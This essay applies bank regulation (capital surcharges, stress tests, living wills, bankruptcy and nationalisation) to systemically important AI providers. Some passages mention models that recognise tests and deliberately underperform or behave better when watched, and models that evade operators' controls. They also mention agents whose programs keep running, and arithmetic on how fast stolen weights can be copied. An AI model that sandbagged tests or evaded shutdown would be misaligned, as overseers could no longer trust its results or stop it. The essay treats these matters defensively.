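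Legal form can matter in banking too. Signature Bank and First Republic, which both failed in 2023, had no holding company, so the stricter American rules didn't apply to them. The Congressional Research Service notes that banks without holding companies do similar business to many banks of the same size that have them. It doesn't suggest that they chose this structure to avoid the rules, but a definition with this gap will miss some firms whatever their motives.

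Companies could also manipulate a measure taken on a single date. If the regulator checks only on 31 December, a company with 6% of computing power could lease out a third of it for that month and report 4%. Its average over the year would still be 5.8%, so Mehta prefers measures that look back over a period. However, these lag behind fast growth. A company whose share rose steadily from 2% to 8% in a year would average only about 5% for that year. Mehta would therefore use a window of between a few weeks and a few quarters, and let regulators tighten controls at once if a model crossed a danger threshold set in advance.

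A good criterion is one that a company can avoid meeting only by becoming less dangerous. If the hospital supplier paid a second company to keep a tested copy of its system ready, its substitutability score would fall because hospitals would be safer. But if the chatbot company moved its chips into a subsidiary to escape designation, the public would be no safer. By this standard, share of essential work is a better criterion than share of chips. FSOC's proposed off-ramp applies the same reasoning by giving firms the chance to fix a problem before they are designated.

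### Regulating activities instead of firms

A regulator could also do without a list of systemic providers. Under an activities-based approach, everyone who carries out a risky activity follows the same rules, whatever their size. For example, any hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients might have to prove every year that it could manage for a week without its usual supplier. This would protect customers of small suppliers too, and the regulator wouldn't have to score each supplier. Suppliers would have no threshold to stay just below, and no official label would lead lenders to think the government would back a supplier.

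This approach has a discouraging record in finance, however. The Congressional Research Service found in 2024 that regulators had rarely pursued new rules for activities since FSOC made regulating activities its priority in 2019. Preferring to regulate activities accomplishes nothing if officials neither designate firms nor write the rules that were supposed to make designation unnecessary.

Some activities are also dangerous mainly because a few large firms carry out most of them, so regulators may need both approaches. A health regulator can require every hospital to test a backup model, and a bank regulator can require the same of every bank. If most of them choose the same backup, they will all have followed the rules, but neither regulator will know how many organisations outside its own sector depend on that company.

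## What could replace capital and stress tests?

A bank on the G-SIB list has to hold a capital surcharge on top of a buffer that depends on a regular stress test. The surcharge reflects the idea that a firm whose failure would do more damage should fail less often. That idea applies equally well to AI providers. But while holding more capital makes a bank less likely to fail, it doesn't prevent many of the ways an AI provider can fail.

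### How the Federal Reserve calculates a surcharge

The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, a white paper from 2015, starts with expected damage. This is the chance that a bank fails in a given year, multiplied by the cost to the financial system if it does. The aim is to make expected damage the same for a systemic bank as for a reference bank, which is large but not systemic. If the reference bank has capital k and its failure would cost L₀, and the systemic bank's failure would cost L₁, the surcharge s has to satisfy

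L₁ × P(k + s) = L₀ × P(k)

where P(k) is the chance that a bank with capital k fails.

To find s, the Federal Reserve needed to know how fast the chance of failure falls as capital rises. It used the yearly profits and losses of the 50 largest American banks between 1987 and 2014, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. The curve it fitted implies that a large bank loses at least 4.4% of these assets about one year in 100, and at least 9.4% about one year in 1,000. A bank fails when a loss uses up too much of its capital, so its chance of failure shrinks in the same way:

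P(k) = a × exp(−k / b)

The constant b is 2.18 percentage points. Both a and k cancel out of the first equation, which leaves

s = b × ln(L₁ / L₀)

If the systemic bank's failure would cost five times as much as the reference bank's, the surcharge is 2.18 × ln 5, or about 3.5% of risk-weighted assets. If the reference bank needs 10% capital, the systemic bank needs 13.5%. Each additional 1.5 points of capital halves the chance of failure, so even a bank whose failure would cost ten times as much as the reference bank's needs only 5 extra points.

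These numbers are less certain than they look. The Federal Reserve's 99% confidence interval for b is roughly 1.9 to 2.4, so the surcharge in the example could be about 3 to 4 points. The choice of reference bank matters far more. With scores based on the international method, JPMorgan Chase's surcharge would be 2.5% to 3.2% if the reference bank were right at the cutoff for the G-SIB list, which is the option the Federal Reserve chose, but 9.6% to 12.4% if it were a bank with $50 billion in assets.

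The costs of a bank's failure are even less certain, because the Federal Reserve never estimated them. It assumed that a bank with twice the systemic score would do twice the damage, but conceded that damage probably rises faster than the score. If damage rose with the square of the score, every surcharge would double. The Clearing House's *TCH Publishes Research Note on the Methodology Used to Calibrate the U.S* (2016) also criticizes the assumed costs, and adds that the estimated link between capital and failure is fragile. The Clearing House is right about the costs, although it represents large banks, which want lower surcharges.

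The sample also has gaps. Banks dropped out of it when they failed, and government rescues in 2008 prevented losses that it would otherwise have included. The Federal Reserve assumed that these gaps roughly cancel out the safety gained from later reforms. It was preparing to finalise its surcharge framework at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, so the surcharges may change.

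### One failure in 500 years

The first equation works for any kind of firm. If a country tolerates a serious failure at an ordinary AI provider once in 100 years, and a systemic provider's failure would do five times as much damage, the systemic provider should fail no more than once in 500 years.

If a provider's service stops once in 200 years because of insolvency and once in 200 years because of a technical fault, such as a defective update, it fails about once in 100 years. If investors put in enough money to make insolvency impossible, the service would still fail once in 200 years. The provider would have to make technical faults 2.5 times rarer to reach the target of one failure in 500 years. It could spend the money on engineers and backup hardware, but then it would no longer have that money as capital.

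No one knows the equivalent of b for engineering work either, meaning how much testing or hardware it takes to halve the chance of failure. Learning this from experience would take far too long. To be 95% confident that providers fail less than once in 500 years, a regulator would need to see about 1,500 provider-years without a failure, which is 300 years for five providers. The Federal Reserve had a similar problem with large banks and handled it by extrapolating from ordinary losses to rare ones. An AI regulator could try the same with outages, since short ones are common enough to count. It would be much harder with wrong answers, because many go unnoticed.

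### Spare chips, insurance and slower releases

The closest substitute for capital is probably spare computing power. A provider that spreads its service evenly over five data centres can lose any one of them and still meet demand if it has 25% more chips than it needs. With two data centres it would need 100% more. If each data centre is down on 1% of days, independently of the others, the provider with five data centres and no spare chips falls short on 4.9% of days. With the extra 25% it falls short on about 0.1%, a fiftyfold improvement, compared with fivefold in the example.

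But a defective model or faulty shared software would run on all five data centres at once. A bank's capital absorbs that bank's own losses, but if a provider has to withdraw its models altogether, its spare chips help its customers only if a rival can use them. A regulator might therefore have to require spare capacity from all the large providers, including the ones least likely to fail.

Insurance can give a company's owners a reason to prevent failures, though it doesn't keep a service running. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage for which it would be legally liable. A safety measure that costs $100 million a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected damage by $250 million a year. The measure is worth having, but the owners can't lose more than their $10 billion, so it saves them only $50 million a year and they won't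 pay for it. They would pay for it if they had to insure against the full $50 billion and the insurer lowered the annual premium by $250 million for developers that took the measure.

A regulator could instead require proof that the company could pay for the damage itself. This would give the owners the same reason to be careful, since they would have $50 billion to lose. Google or Microsoft could provide the proof easily. The developer in the example couldn't, so the rule would either keep it out of the market or force it to merge.

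Insurance depends on insurers being able to tell which developers are careful and to estimate, at least roughly, how often models fail badly. Insurers also prefer claims to arrive a few at a time, but a flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands in a week. If they refuse to cover that risk, the government may end up as the insurer, which brings back the implicit guarantee. Liability insurance also covers only what a company legally owes, and contracts for online services often limit that to a refund, so customers would still bear most of the cost of an outage.

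Limits on deployment reduce the cost of a failure instead of its likelihood. The simplest version is to release each update to a few users first. If a provider starts with 5% of users and catches 90% of serious defects at that stage, the average defect reaches

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

of users. Expected damage falls by a factor of about seven, even though the provider makes as many defective updates as before. The price is a delay, which matters when an update fixes a security hole. Slow releases also do little about a defect that takes months to notice, because every user will have the update by then.

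### Mehta's safety buffers

Pranav Mehta, who proposed the "Systemically Important AI Institution" tier, has the most detailed plan for replacing capital. Mehta would score each model on three measures and apply stricter controls to models with worse scores, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. The plan starts with the models that laboratories use internally, which are often their most capable and which regulators see least.

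The first measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), is a rough estimate of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the autonomy of the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, on a similar scale, based on how many users and other systems it could affect.

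Mehta's example is an invented research agent. C is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, A is 0.70 and R is 0.15, because only about 400 researchers use the agent but its code can enter software that other systems rely on. Multiplying the three gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. However, the laboratory hasn't fully disclosed which tools the agent can use, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. Mehta uses those upper values, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the agent above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. The agent might have stayed below that threshold if the laboratory had disclosed more.

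The second measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour gets a weight for the testers' independence and another for how much access they had:

CRTH = Σ (hours × independence × access)

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
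| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the agent falls well short. It also fails on the third measure, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS). This score, from 0 to 1, reflects how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. The agent needs 0.75 but scores 0.62, mainly because it gets less reliable on long tasks. The laboratory would have to cut the agent off from most of the network, stop its code from reaching other systems, add no users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

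Laboratories could game all three measures. A laboratory could lower its ECAR by splitting one agent into several that work together, each with fewer permissions. It could also train a small model on a large one's answers and report only the computing power for the small one. Mehta expects laboratories to choose flattering values for autonomy and reach, as banks did when they used their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets. Bank regulators responded by setting a floor, so a bank's own figure can't bring the total below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. The AI equivalent would be a standard table for choosing these values, with outside audits.

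A laboratory could easily game CRTH by adding hours of low-value testing. The laboratory in the example is 412 weighted hours short, which it could make up by having its own staff spend about 1,370 more hours repeating attacks that have already failed. Mehta would discount repeated work. The access weights do give laboratories a good incentive to grant outside testers more access. With its current access, the national institute would need 1,030 more hours to close the gap, but it would need only 364 more if the laboratory gave it full access for all of its testing.

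ARS is the most vulnerable because a laboratory can train a model on questions like those in the test. A model that refuses almost everything might also score well on consistent refusals while being useless to its customers.

ECAR has a flaw even if nobody cheats. It measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders, so if every model became twice as autonomous, no model's A would change. G-SIB scores likewise stay the same when all banks grow together. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage, and C would still rise as developers trained larger models. But a regulator would want at least one fixed measure of what the models can do without human approval.

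Mehta would partly make up for this by tightening the rules for everyone when capabilities rise quickly and relaxing them in quieter periods. Bank regulators have a similar tool, the countercyclical buffer, which they set based partly on how fast lending is growing relative to the economy. But quieter periods may be a bad time to relax the rules for AI providers. Customers keep building a model into their hospitals and payment systems after its capabilities stop improving, so a failure could do more harm during a plateau.

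Mehta makes clear that the thresholds in the example are placeholders, and nobody has shown that a model with an ARS of 0.75 fails less often than one with 0.62. Without that evidence, the measures can't be used to work out how much testing a fivefold reduction requires. They could still be useful as a checklist that requires laboratories to record what their agents can reach and who has tested them. Mehta accepts that ratios and tiers might give false assurance and wants to test them in exercises first.

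### From a recession to a capital requirement

A bank stress test begins with an invented recession. The Federal Reserve (2026) combines it with data from each bank and uses its own models to project the bank's results over nine quarters. In the 2026 scenario, described by the Federal Reserve in June, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall 30%, commercial property falls 39% and shares fall 58%. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* gives these totals for the 32 banks in the test:

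| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Income after running costs, before losses | 719 |
| Money set aside for bad loans | −635 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37 |
| Losses on securities and other items | −46 |
| **Profit before tax** | **1** |

The headline loss figure is $708 billion, slightly less than the table implies, because banks had already set aside some money for bad loans and would add to it. Credit cards account for $203 billion. The banks roughly break even over the whole period but do worst in the first year. Their combined capital ratio, which compares their highest-quality capital with risk-weighted assets, falls from 12.8% to 11.2% before recovering to 12.7%. Every bank passes by staying above the 4.5% minimum, and First Citizens comes closest to it, at 6.7%.

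The result then feeds into how much capital each bank has to hold in normal times. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) adds three numbers for the largest banks:

requirement = 4.5% minimum + stress capital buffer + G-SIB surcharge

The buffer depends largely on how far the bank's ratio falls in the test, and is never below 2.5%. A bank that would lose 4 points in a severe recession needs to start about 4 points above the minimum. Morgan Stanley's requirement is 4.5 (minimum) + 4.3 (buffer) + 3.0 (surcharge) = 11.8%. JPMorgan Chase has the highest surcharge, but its buffer is the lowest allowed, so it needs slightly less: 4.5 + 2.5 + 4.5 = 11.5%.

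This year the Federal Reserve skipped the last step and kept the old buffers until 2027 so that the public could comment on its models first. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the decision, objecting that it froze the buffers at "outdated levels" (Barr 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*).

### Four stress tests for an AI provider

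An AI regulator could copy this sequence, from a scenario to a measured result to a requirement, without using capital. It would need several scenarios, since an outage and a theft have almost nothing in common. In the table below, essential work means work that hospitals, banks, power companies and similar customers can't go a day without. The pass marks are illustrative.

| Scenario | What the regulator measures | Pass mark |
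|---|---|---|
| The provider's largest data-centre supplier goes offline for a week | Remaining capacity divided by essential work, and the time it takes to move that work | A ratio of at least 1, with essential work running again within an hour |
| An update contains a fault that the regulator has planted | The share of users who receive it before the provider notices, and the time it takes to undo | At most 5% of users, and one hour to undo |
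| The regulator's own team tries to steal the model's weights | How much it copies before an alarm stops it | Less than half of the weights |
| A large rival fails and its customers all arrive | How much of the rival's essential work the remaining providers can take on together | All of it within a day, without dropping their own essential work |

The first scenario is the most like a bank stress test. Suppose a provider has 100 units of capacity, half of it from one cloud company, and 85 units of work on a busy day. Losing that company would leave it with 50 units. If 40 of the 85 units of work are essential, the ratio of remaining capacity to essential work is 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, and the provider passes as long as it can pause its other customers quickly. If essential work grows to 60 units, the ratio falls to 0.83 and the provider has to arrange 10 more units with another supplier.

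The regulator should sometimes make the provider move real work to another supplier's chips, perhaps a tenth of it on a night when demand is low. Calculations alone can't prove that the move would work, because the model has to be ready to run on those chips and customers' software has to be able to reach it there.

For the defective update, the regulator could alter a copy of the model to make one particular mistake and have the provider release it to simulated users. A large provider would see the mistake much sooner than a small one. Suppose the mistake affects one request in 10,000. A provider with 10 million requests a day would send 500,000 to the update in the 5% stage and get about 50 wrong answers on the first day. A small supplier with 2,000 requests a day would send 100 and wait about 100 days for a single wrong answer. Small suppliers should instead have to run each update on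 thousands of old cases with known answers.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with them and enough chips can run a copy. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and thieves can send out 1 gigabit per second, copying them takes about four and a half hours, so an alarm after an hour stops the theft with less than a quarter copied. At 10 gigabits per second, copying takes 27 minutes, and the same alarm comes too late. A provider could pass a test of whether it can stop a theft in time by slowing its outgoing connections, which would also make a real theft harder.

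No one can recall a stolen copy, though, so a second exercise should begin after the theft has succeeded. Mehta proposes such exercises, including one in which an insider tries to smuggle out a laboratory's internal agent. They would measure how long the intruder goes unnoticed, how quickly officials deal with the report and how many organisations adopt the recommended defences. The provider's service might run normally throughout, so a regulator who watched only for outages would miss the theft.

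A regulator would have to test all the providers together to find out whether they could absorb a failed rival's customers. In the earlier example of a provider with 30% of the market, its rivals had room for about 12 of its 30 units of work. They would pass if no more than 12 of those units were essential and they served these first. But testing each provider separately could count the same capacity twice. Three rivals might each report room for six more units, when two of them plan to rent the same six units of spare chips from one cloud company. The real total would then be 12, not 18. To catch this, the regulator would also have to check the providers' plans against the cloud companies' figures.

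Systemic providers should face harsher tests than ordinary ones. An ordinary provider might have to survive the loss of one data centre, and a systemic one the loss of a whole supplier. Ideally the first would be a once-in-100-years event and the second a once-in-500-years event, but there is too little history to estimate this reliably, so the regulator would have to use its judgement. A provider that failed a test could be barred from taking on new essential customers until it passed. This would stop it from making its position worse while it fixed the problem, much as limits on dividends do for banks that fall below their capital buffers.

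### Preparing for the test

Banks have spent years asking for more information about their stress tests, and sued the Federal Reserve over it in December 2024. They have now got most of what they wanted. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to seek comments on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028. The Federal Reserve expects capital requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with no material change in their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

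Barr cast the only vote against. Barr (2025) had warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that disclosure would let banks game the test and give "illusory comfort". In a speech summarised in *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*, he compared full disclosure to handing out an exam in advance. A bank that knows how the models treat each kind of loan can move towards loans that look safer in the models but aren't. Banks reply that outside comments make the models more accurate and that disclosure helps them plan. Both claims are probably true, and how much a bank can gain by gaming the test depends on how bad the models' mistakes are.

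How much an AI regulator should reveal about a test in advance depends on the scenario. A provider that knows it will be tested on losing its largest supplier can prepare by signing a contract with a second one, which makes it safer. The regulator should therefore publish that scenario years ahead and hide only the date, so that the provider can't bring in extra engineers for the test. If the regulator instead plants a fault for the provider to find, it has to keep the fault secret, because a provider that knew what it was could look only for that fault.

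A model may also realise that its behaviour is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with banks. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised, and a model could just as well behave better than it otherwise would. A high ARS might then be misleading even if the laboratory had been completely honest.

Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, reportedly thinks bank regulators should stop using stress tests to set capital and instead use them to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. A similar approach seems right for behavioural tests of AI. A bad result is a good reason to restrict a model, but regulators shouldn't relax the provider's rules after a good one, because it is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Regulators could learn more from samples of the model's real work, where there is no test for it to recognise,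 but hospitals and banks would have to agree to share those samples.

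## How could a failed AI provider be wound down?

A company can pass every stress test and still fail, so the largest banks have to plan for their own collapse, and the FDIC has emergency powers to take one over. Those powers cover only financial companies, so a failed AI provider would go through ordinary bankruptcy, which exists mainly to recover money for creditors.

### How the FDIC would take over a giant bank

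With a small bank, the FDIC usually needs only a weekend. It takes control on a Friday evening, and the branches open as normal on Monday morning. A giant bank has subsidiaries in many countries and would take much longer. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. Two agencies, normally the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, recommend a takeover. The Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the President, and must find that no private rescue is available and that ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability.
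2. The FDIC takes control of the parent company only. The subsidiaries that hold deposits and serve customers stay open.
3. The FDIC sets up a temporary "bridge" company and gives it nearly everything the parent owns, including the subsidiaries. The parent's shares and unsecured long-term debt stay behind.
4. A new board and chief executive take over, and most of the staff keep their jobs. A government fund can lend the bridge company cash, which it has to repay.
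5. The bridge company sells or closes some of its businesses, and creditors exchange their claims for securities in what remains. The process would probably take nine months or longer.

Suppose a banking group has assets of 100 and loses 11:

| | Before the loss | After the loss | Bridge company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 89 | 89 |
| Deposits and other debts of the subsidiaries | 80 | 80 | 80 |
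| Parent's long-term debt | 12 | 12 | Left behind |
| Capital | 8 | −3 | 9 |

The group owed 3 more than its assets were worth, but the bridge company has capital of 9 because it doesn't owe the 12 of long-term debt. The holders of that debt receive the new company's shares and so recover 75% of their money. Depositors are fully protected, while the old shareholders get nothing. The Federal Reserve requires the largest banks to issue long-term debt so that someone other than depositors can bear losses like these.

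If the group lost 25 instead, the capital and the long-term debt together would fall 5 short. The legal scholar Arthur Wilmarth argues that the FDIC's plan is inadequate for this reason and leaves bailouts possible. No one has tested the plan on a G-SIB. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, conceded that until someone does, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done", according to the ABA Banking Journal.

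### What regulators found in the living wills

A bank's living will has to show how the bank could go through ordinary bankruptcy in an orderly way, with the FDIC's powers as a backup. AI providers have only ordinary bankruptcy, so living wills are a closer model for them than the FDIC's powers are.

According to Sullivan & Cromwell, regulators expect a bank's wind-down plan to cover capital and cash, payments, services that subsidiaries share or buy from outside, and which businesses the bank could sell separately. Shared services matter because a solvent subsidiary may be unable to open if its computer systems belong to a bankrupt sister company.

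In 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected early plans from five of the eight largest banks as not credible or unlikely to allow an orderly bankruptcy (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). The five were Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. One agency also rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the other rejected Morgan Stanley's. A bank that didn't fix its plan by October risked higher capital requirements or limits on its growth. If it still hadn't fixed the plan two years after those restrictions began, regulators could make it sell businesses.

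By 2024 the faults were narrower and concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Bloomberg (2024) reported that JPMorgan Chase couldn't update some economic conditions when it calculated how much capital and cash its plan needed. Bank of America's plan wouldn't work for some derivatives, and Goldman Sachs's plan didn't fully reflect how complex its derivatives were.

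Regulators checked whether Citigroup could unwind its derivatives in conditions other than those in its plan, and found "material limitations", NBC Connecticut reported. The FDIC considered this a "deficiency", a weakness that could undermine the plan. The Federal Reserve considered it only a "shortcoming", a weakness that raises questions about whether the plan would work, according to its *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024). When the two agencies disagree in this way, the less severe finding applies.

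Citigroup then built a new forecasting system (Banking Dive). In the latest round, regulators found no faults in any of the eight plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). Jonathan Gould, who heads another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), abstained from the FDIC's vote. He called the process seriously flawed and said a real failure would "almost certainly not" follow the plan (OCC, 2026).

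He is probably right about that, but knowing which subsidiaries share a computer system will help a bank in any kind of failure. An AI regulator should copy the Citigroup exercise and test a provider's plan in conditions the provider didn't choose.

### What has to keep running at an AI developer

Now suppose a frontier developer runs out of money while hospitals and banks still depend on its models. Some of its work has to continue, whoever ends up owning the company:

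| What must continue | What it depends on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the models | Rented chips, cloud contracts, engineers and cash to pay for them | A cloud company stops service over unpaid bills |
| Security of the weights | Security staff and strict control over who can copy files | Staff leave, and bidders ask to inspect what they're buying |
| Monitoring for misuse | Reviewers and the computing power to screen requests | Managers cut a cost that brings in no revenue |
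| Customers' data | Storage, encryption keys and the company's privacy promises | A buyer wants the data for something else |

Key staff may be the hardest to keep. Developers pay their researchers and engineers partly in shares, which would be nearly worthless after a failure, and rivals would try to hire them immediately. The FDIC plans to retain important employees at a failed bank, and an AI developer's plan would need cash to do the same. Keeping the few people who know how to run the models across thousands of chips, or who hold the encryption keys, would matter more than keeping famous researchers.

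### What ordinary bankruptcy would do

A large developer would almost certainly file under Chapter 11 and keep operating while it sold itself or renegotiated its debts. Once it filed, creditors would have to stop collecting. The developer could keep a contract it needed if it made up the missed payments, and could drop one it didn't need, which would leave the supplier with a claim for damages.

Many contracts let one side withdraw if the other becomes insolvent. American bankruptcy law generally overrides such clauses, so a cloud company couldn't cut off a developer just because it had filed. But there are other ways to lose a contract:

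- A cloud company that validly ends the contract over missed payments before the developer files doesn't have to restore it.
- A lender doesn't have to pay out money that it has promised but not yet lent.
- Some licences, perhaps including those for software or training data, can't pass to a buyer without the licensor's consent.
- A foreign supplier with no business in the United States might ignore the American court.

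The developer therefore has to file while its important contracts are still in force and it has enough cash to pay for new computing power. A living will could set a trigger for filing, such as having enough cash for less than three months of running costs.

Bankruptcy could make a developer's finances look much better at first. In this invented example, it pauses research and stops paying interest:

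| $ million a month | Before filing | After filing | After half the revenue goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Computing power for customers | −500 | −500 | −500 |
| Staff, security and monitoring | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Research and training | −600 | 0 | 0 |
| Interest | −150 | 0 | 0 |
| **Left over** | **−450** | **300** | **−200** |

The developer needs no public money to keep its service running if customers stay. But if it loses half its revenue and can't return any chips, it needs $1.8 billion to last nine months. Customers might leave because they fear that others will, like depositors in a bank run, or because the models fall behind while research is paused. New lenders can provide cash in bankruptcy, and the court can let them be repaid before older creditors. But no public fund is required to step in if private lenders refuse.

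Dropping research contracts also moves losses to the owners of the data centres, who would be left with a claim against a bankrupt customer.

New Consensus gives the fullest account of how bankruptcy might harm the public. It warns that liquidation could shut down the service abruptly, that a foreign adversary could buy the model weights and a data broker could buy intimate user data, and that a large surviving competitor might buy the rest. An abrupt shutdown is mainly a risk in Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells off the company, and a developer would enter Chapter 7 only if a Chapter 11 reorganization failed. The government can already block many foreign purchases on national security grounds, and a bankruptcy court can restrict the sale of personal data.

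The argument about misuse seems stronger to me. A manager with a duty to creditors has little reason to spend $20 million a month looking for people who use the model to plan attacks, unless the law requires it or a buyer would pay less for the company if the monitoring stopped.

### Three plans for public ownership

New Consensus wants Congress to create a public receiver, "FDIC-Tech", which could seize a failing systemic technology company, remove its managers and run it as a bridge company. A failed developer would then become a non-profit research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Failed cloud companies would become public computing utilities. A levy on the AI industry would pay for this.

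To stop the government from overpaying, New Consensus would value a company at what its equipment would sell for today, plus the value of software and patents that have already earned money, minus its debts. It would count expected future profits as zero. This is reasonable for a company with no future, but it could badly undervalue one that is only short of cash, and that company's shareholders would sue.

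Asad Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, sets out a more modest plan for public bodies, such as the national laboratories, to buy data centres from bankrupt owners at a steep discount after a crash and turn them into a public cloud. It warns public buyers not to bid up the prices. Government would also pay for useful AI research that companies had dropped. The paper opposes bailouts, as does Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*.

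In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would keep more of the companies but split each in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, and the part that runs them would become a utility, like a local water company.

| | What becomes public | Who pays | How customers keep their service |
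|---|---|---|---|
| New Consensus | The whole company | AI companies, through a levy | The receiver runs it from the first day |
| Ramzanali | Some data centres and research | Taxpayers | Mostly left to bankruptcy |
| Schneier and Sanders | Model development and computing | Taxpayers | Public agencies take over |

Only New Consensus has a detailed plan for the first week, the period that matters most to a hospital. But a research institute free from pressure to release products might not be a good long-term supplier for the hospital.

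The most obvious objection to a public laboratory is its cost. Schneier and Sanders say that frontier models lose their value within months, so the laboratory would have to keep paying for new ones or fall behind. They reply that it wouldn't need to join a race between companies, and that Congress already manages a $200 billion research budget. That reply works if the aim is good public research, but it is less convincing if customers need the best model available. If free rivals are only a few months behind, as the essay also says, many customers could switch to those instead.

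The levy would give lenders a partial guarantee, even though New Consensus wants to end bailouts. In an earlier example, a company was worth 40 and owed 100. Suppose 60 of the debt is senior, which means it has to be repaid first. In bankruptcy, the senior lenders would get 40. New Consensus would have the government take on the senior debt, so they would get all 60 and the levy would cover the missing 20. The receiver could avoid this by taking the company's assets and leaving the senior lenders to share the 40. The industry would also have to build up the fund before a crash, because few healthy companies might be left to pay into it afterwards.

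Some readers of Schneier's blog doubted that the current administration would run the laboratories for the public good. Mehta worries that even an agency that only collects safety reports could demand back doors or punish laboratories that fall out of favour. A government that owned the models could do more, and with less resistance. Mehta's safeguards include limits on how officials use data, court review and laws that expire unless Congress renews them. These would help, but I think the best protection is a short period of public control that ends in a sale if there is a suitable buyer.

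Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that public ownership wouldn't stop employers from using AI to cheapen labour. That is a fair criticism of nationalisation as a way to help workers, but it doesn't affect the case for keeping an AI provider running when a hospital depends on it.

Ownership also changes the government's incentives. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), an essay on the senator's proposal for public stakes in AI companies, argues that companies offer the state shares because they expect more valuable favours in return. David Sacks (Ma, 2026) and the Cato Institute (2026) also oppose public stakes. All three are discussing healthy companies. If the shareholders of a failed company lose everything, they have no shares to trade for favours. But a government that owns one developer and regulates its rivals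 still has a reason to favour its own.

### Escrow and exit plans

Companies could handle part of a wind-down without a public receiver. In an escrow arrangement, a developer leaves a copy of its software with a neutral third party, which releases it if the developer fails. New Consensus would require this for code, along with technical documents and plans for keeping important services running.

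Weights are harder to put in escrow than ordinary software. They are useless without suitable chips, the software that runs them and people who know how to operate both. An escrowed copy also goes out of date with each new model, and each extra copy could be stolen. If 100 hospitals each held one, and each had an independent 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 63%. It would be safer to have one well-guarded copy and an operator who has already practised running it.

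A customer who licenses software can generally keep using it if the bankrupt owner drops the contract, and can get it from escrow if the contract allows. Customers who only send requests to the developer's computers probably don't have the same protection, because they are buying a service. The escrow agreement should therefore give rights to the backup operator and set aside cash to pay it, held where other creditors can't reach it. In the earlier example, covering losses of $200 million a month for three months would take $600 million.

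Customers can prepare for a provider's failure by making an exit plan. A hospital would list every task that uses the model, keep its own copies of its instructions and test cases, test another supplier and rehearse a day without AI. It can do this without the developer's permission, and the plan would work in an outage as well as a bankruptcy. But if all the hospitals switch in the same week, rival providers may not have enough spare chips to serve them. A bridge company that kept the failed provider's service running for three months would give hospitals time to switch in stages.

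### Switching off a dangerous model

Even a solvent developer may have a model that it ought to withdraw, for example because the model has begun to help attackers or evade its operators' controls. Mehta treats a plan for withdrawing such a model as the AI equivalent of a living will. The plan would commit the developer in advance to a way of interrupting or retiring a dangerous model, and writing it would reveal who depends on the model. Mehta notes that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy contained commitments to pause, but that a 2026 rewrite replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

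A useful plan would name who can order a shutdown and what evidence they need. It would list every copy of the model, including those used internally or stored on cloud companies' servers. Engineers would have to cancel the passwords and permissions of AI agents in the middle of a task, since an agent may have started programs that keep running without it. Customers would need an older model to fall back on, and investigators would need a locked copy to study.

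A shutdown works on hosted models, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but not on stolen or published weights.

Preparing for a provider's bankruptcy conflicts with preparing for a dangerous model, because the first means making the model hard to stop and the second means making it easy. Suppose a model runs in five data centres, and that each is working 99% of the time and has a 99% chance of shutting down when ordered to, independently of the others. At least one will almost always be working, but the chance that all five would shut down when ordered to is only 95%. With one data centre, the model would be available 99% of the time and there would be a 99% chance of stopping it.

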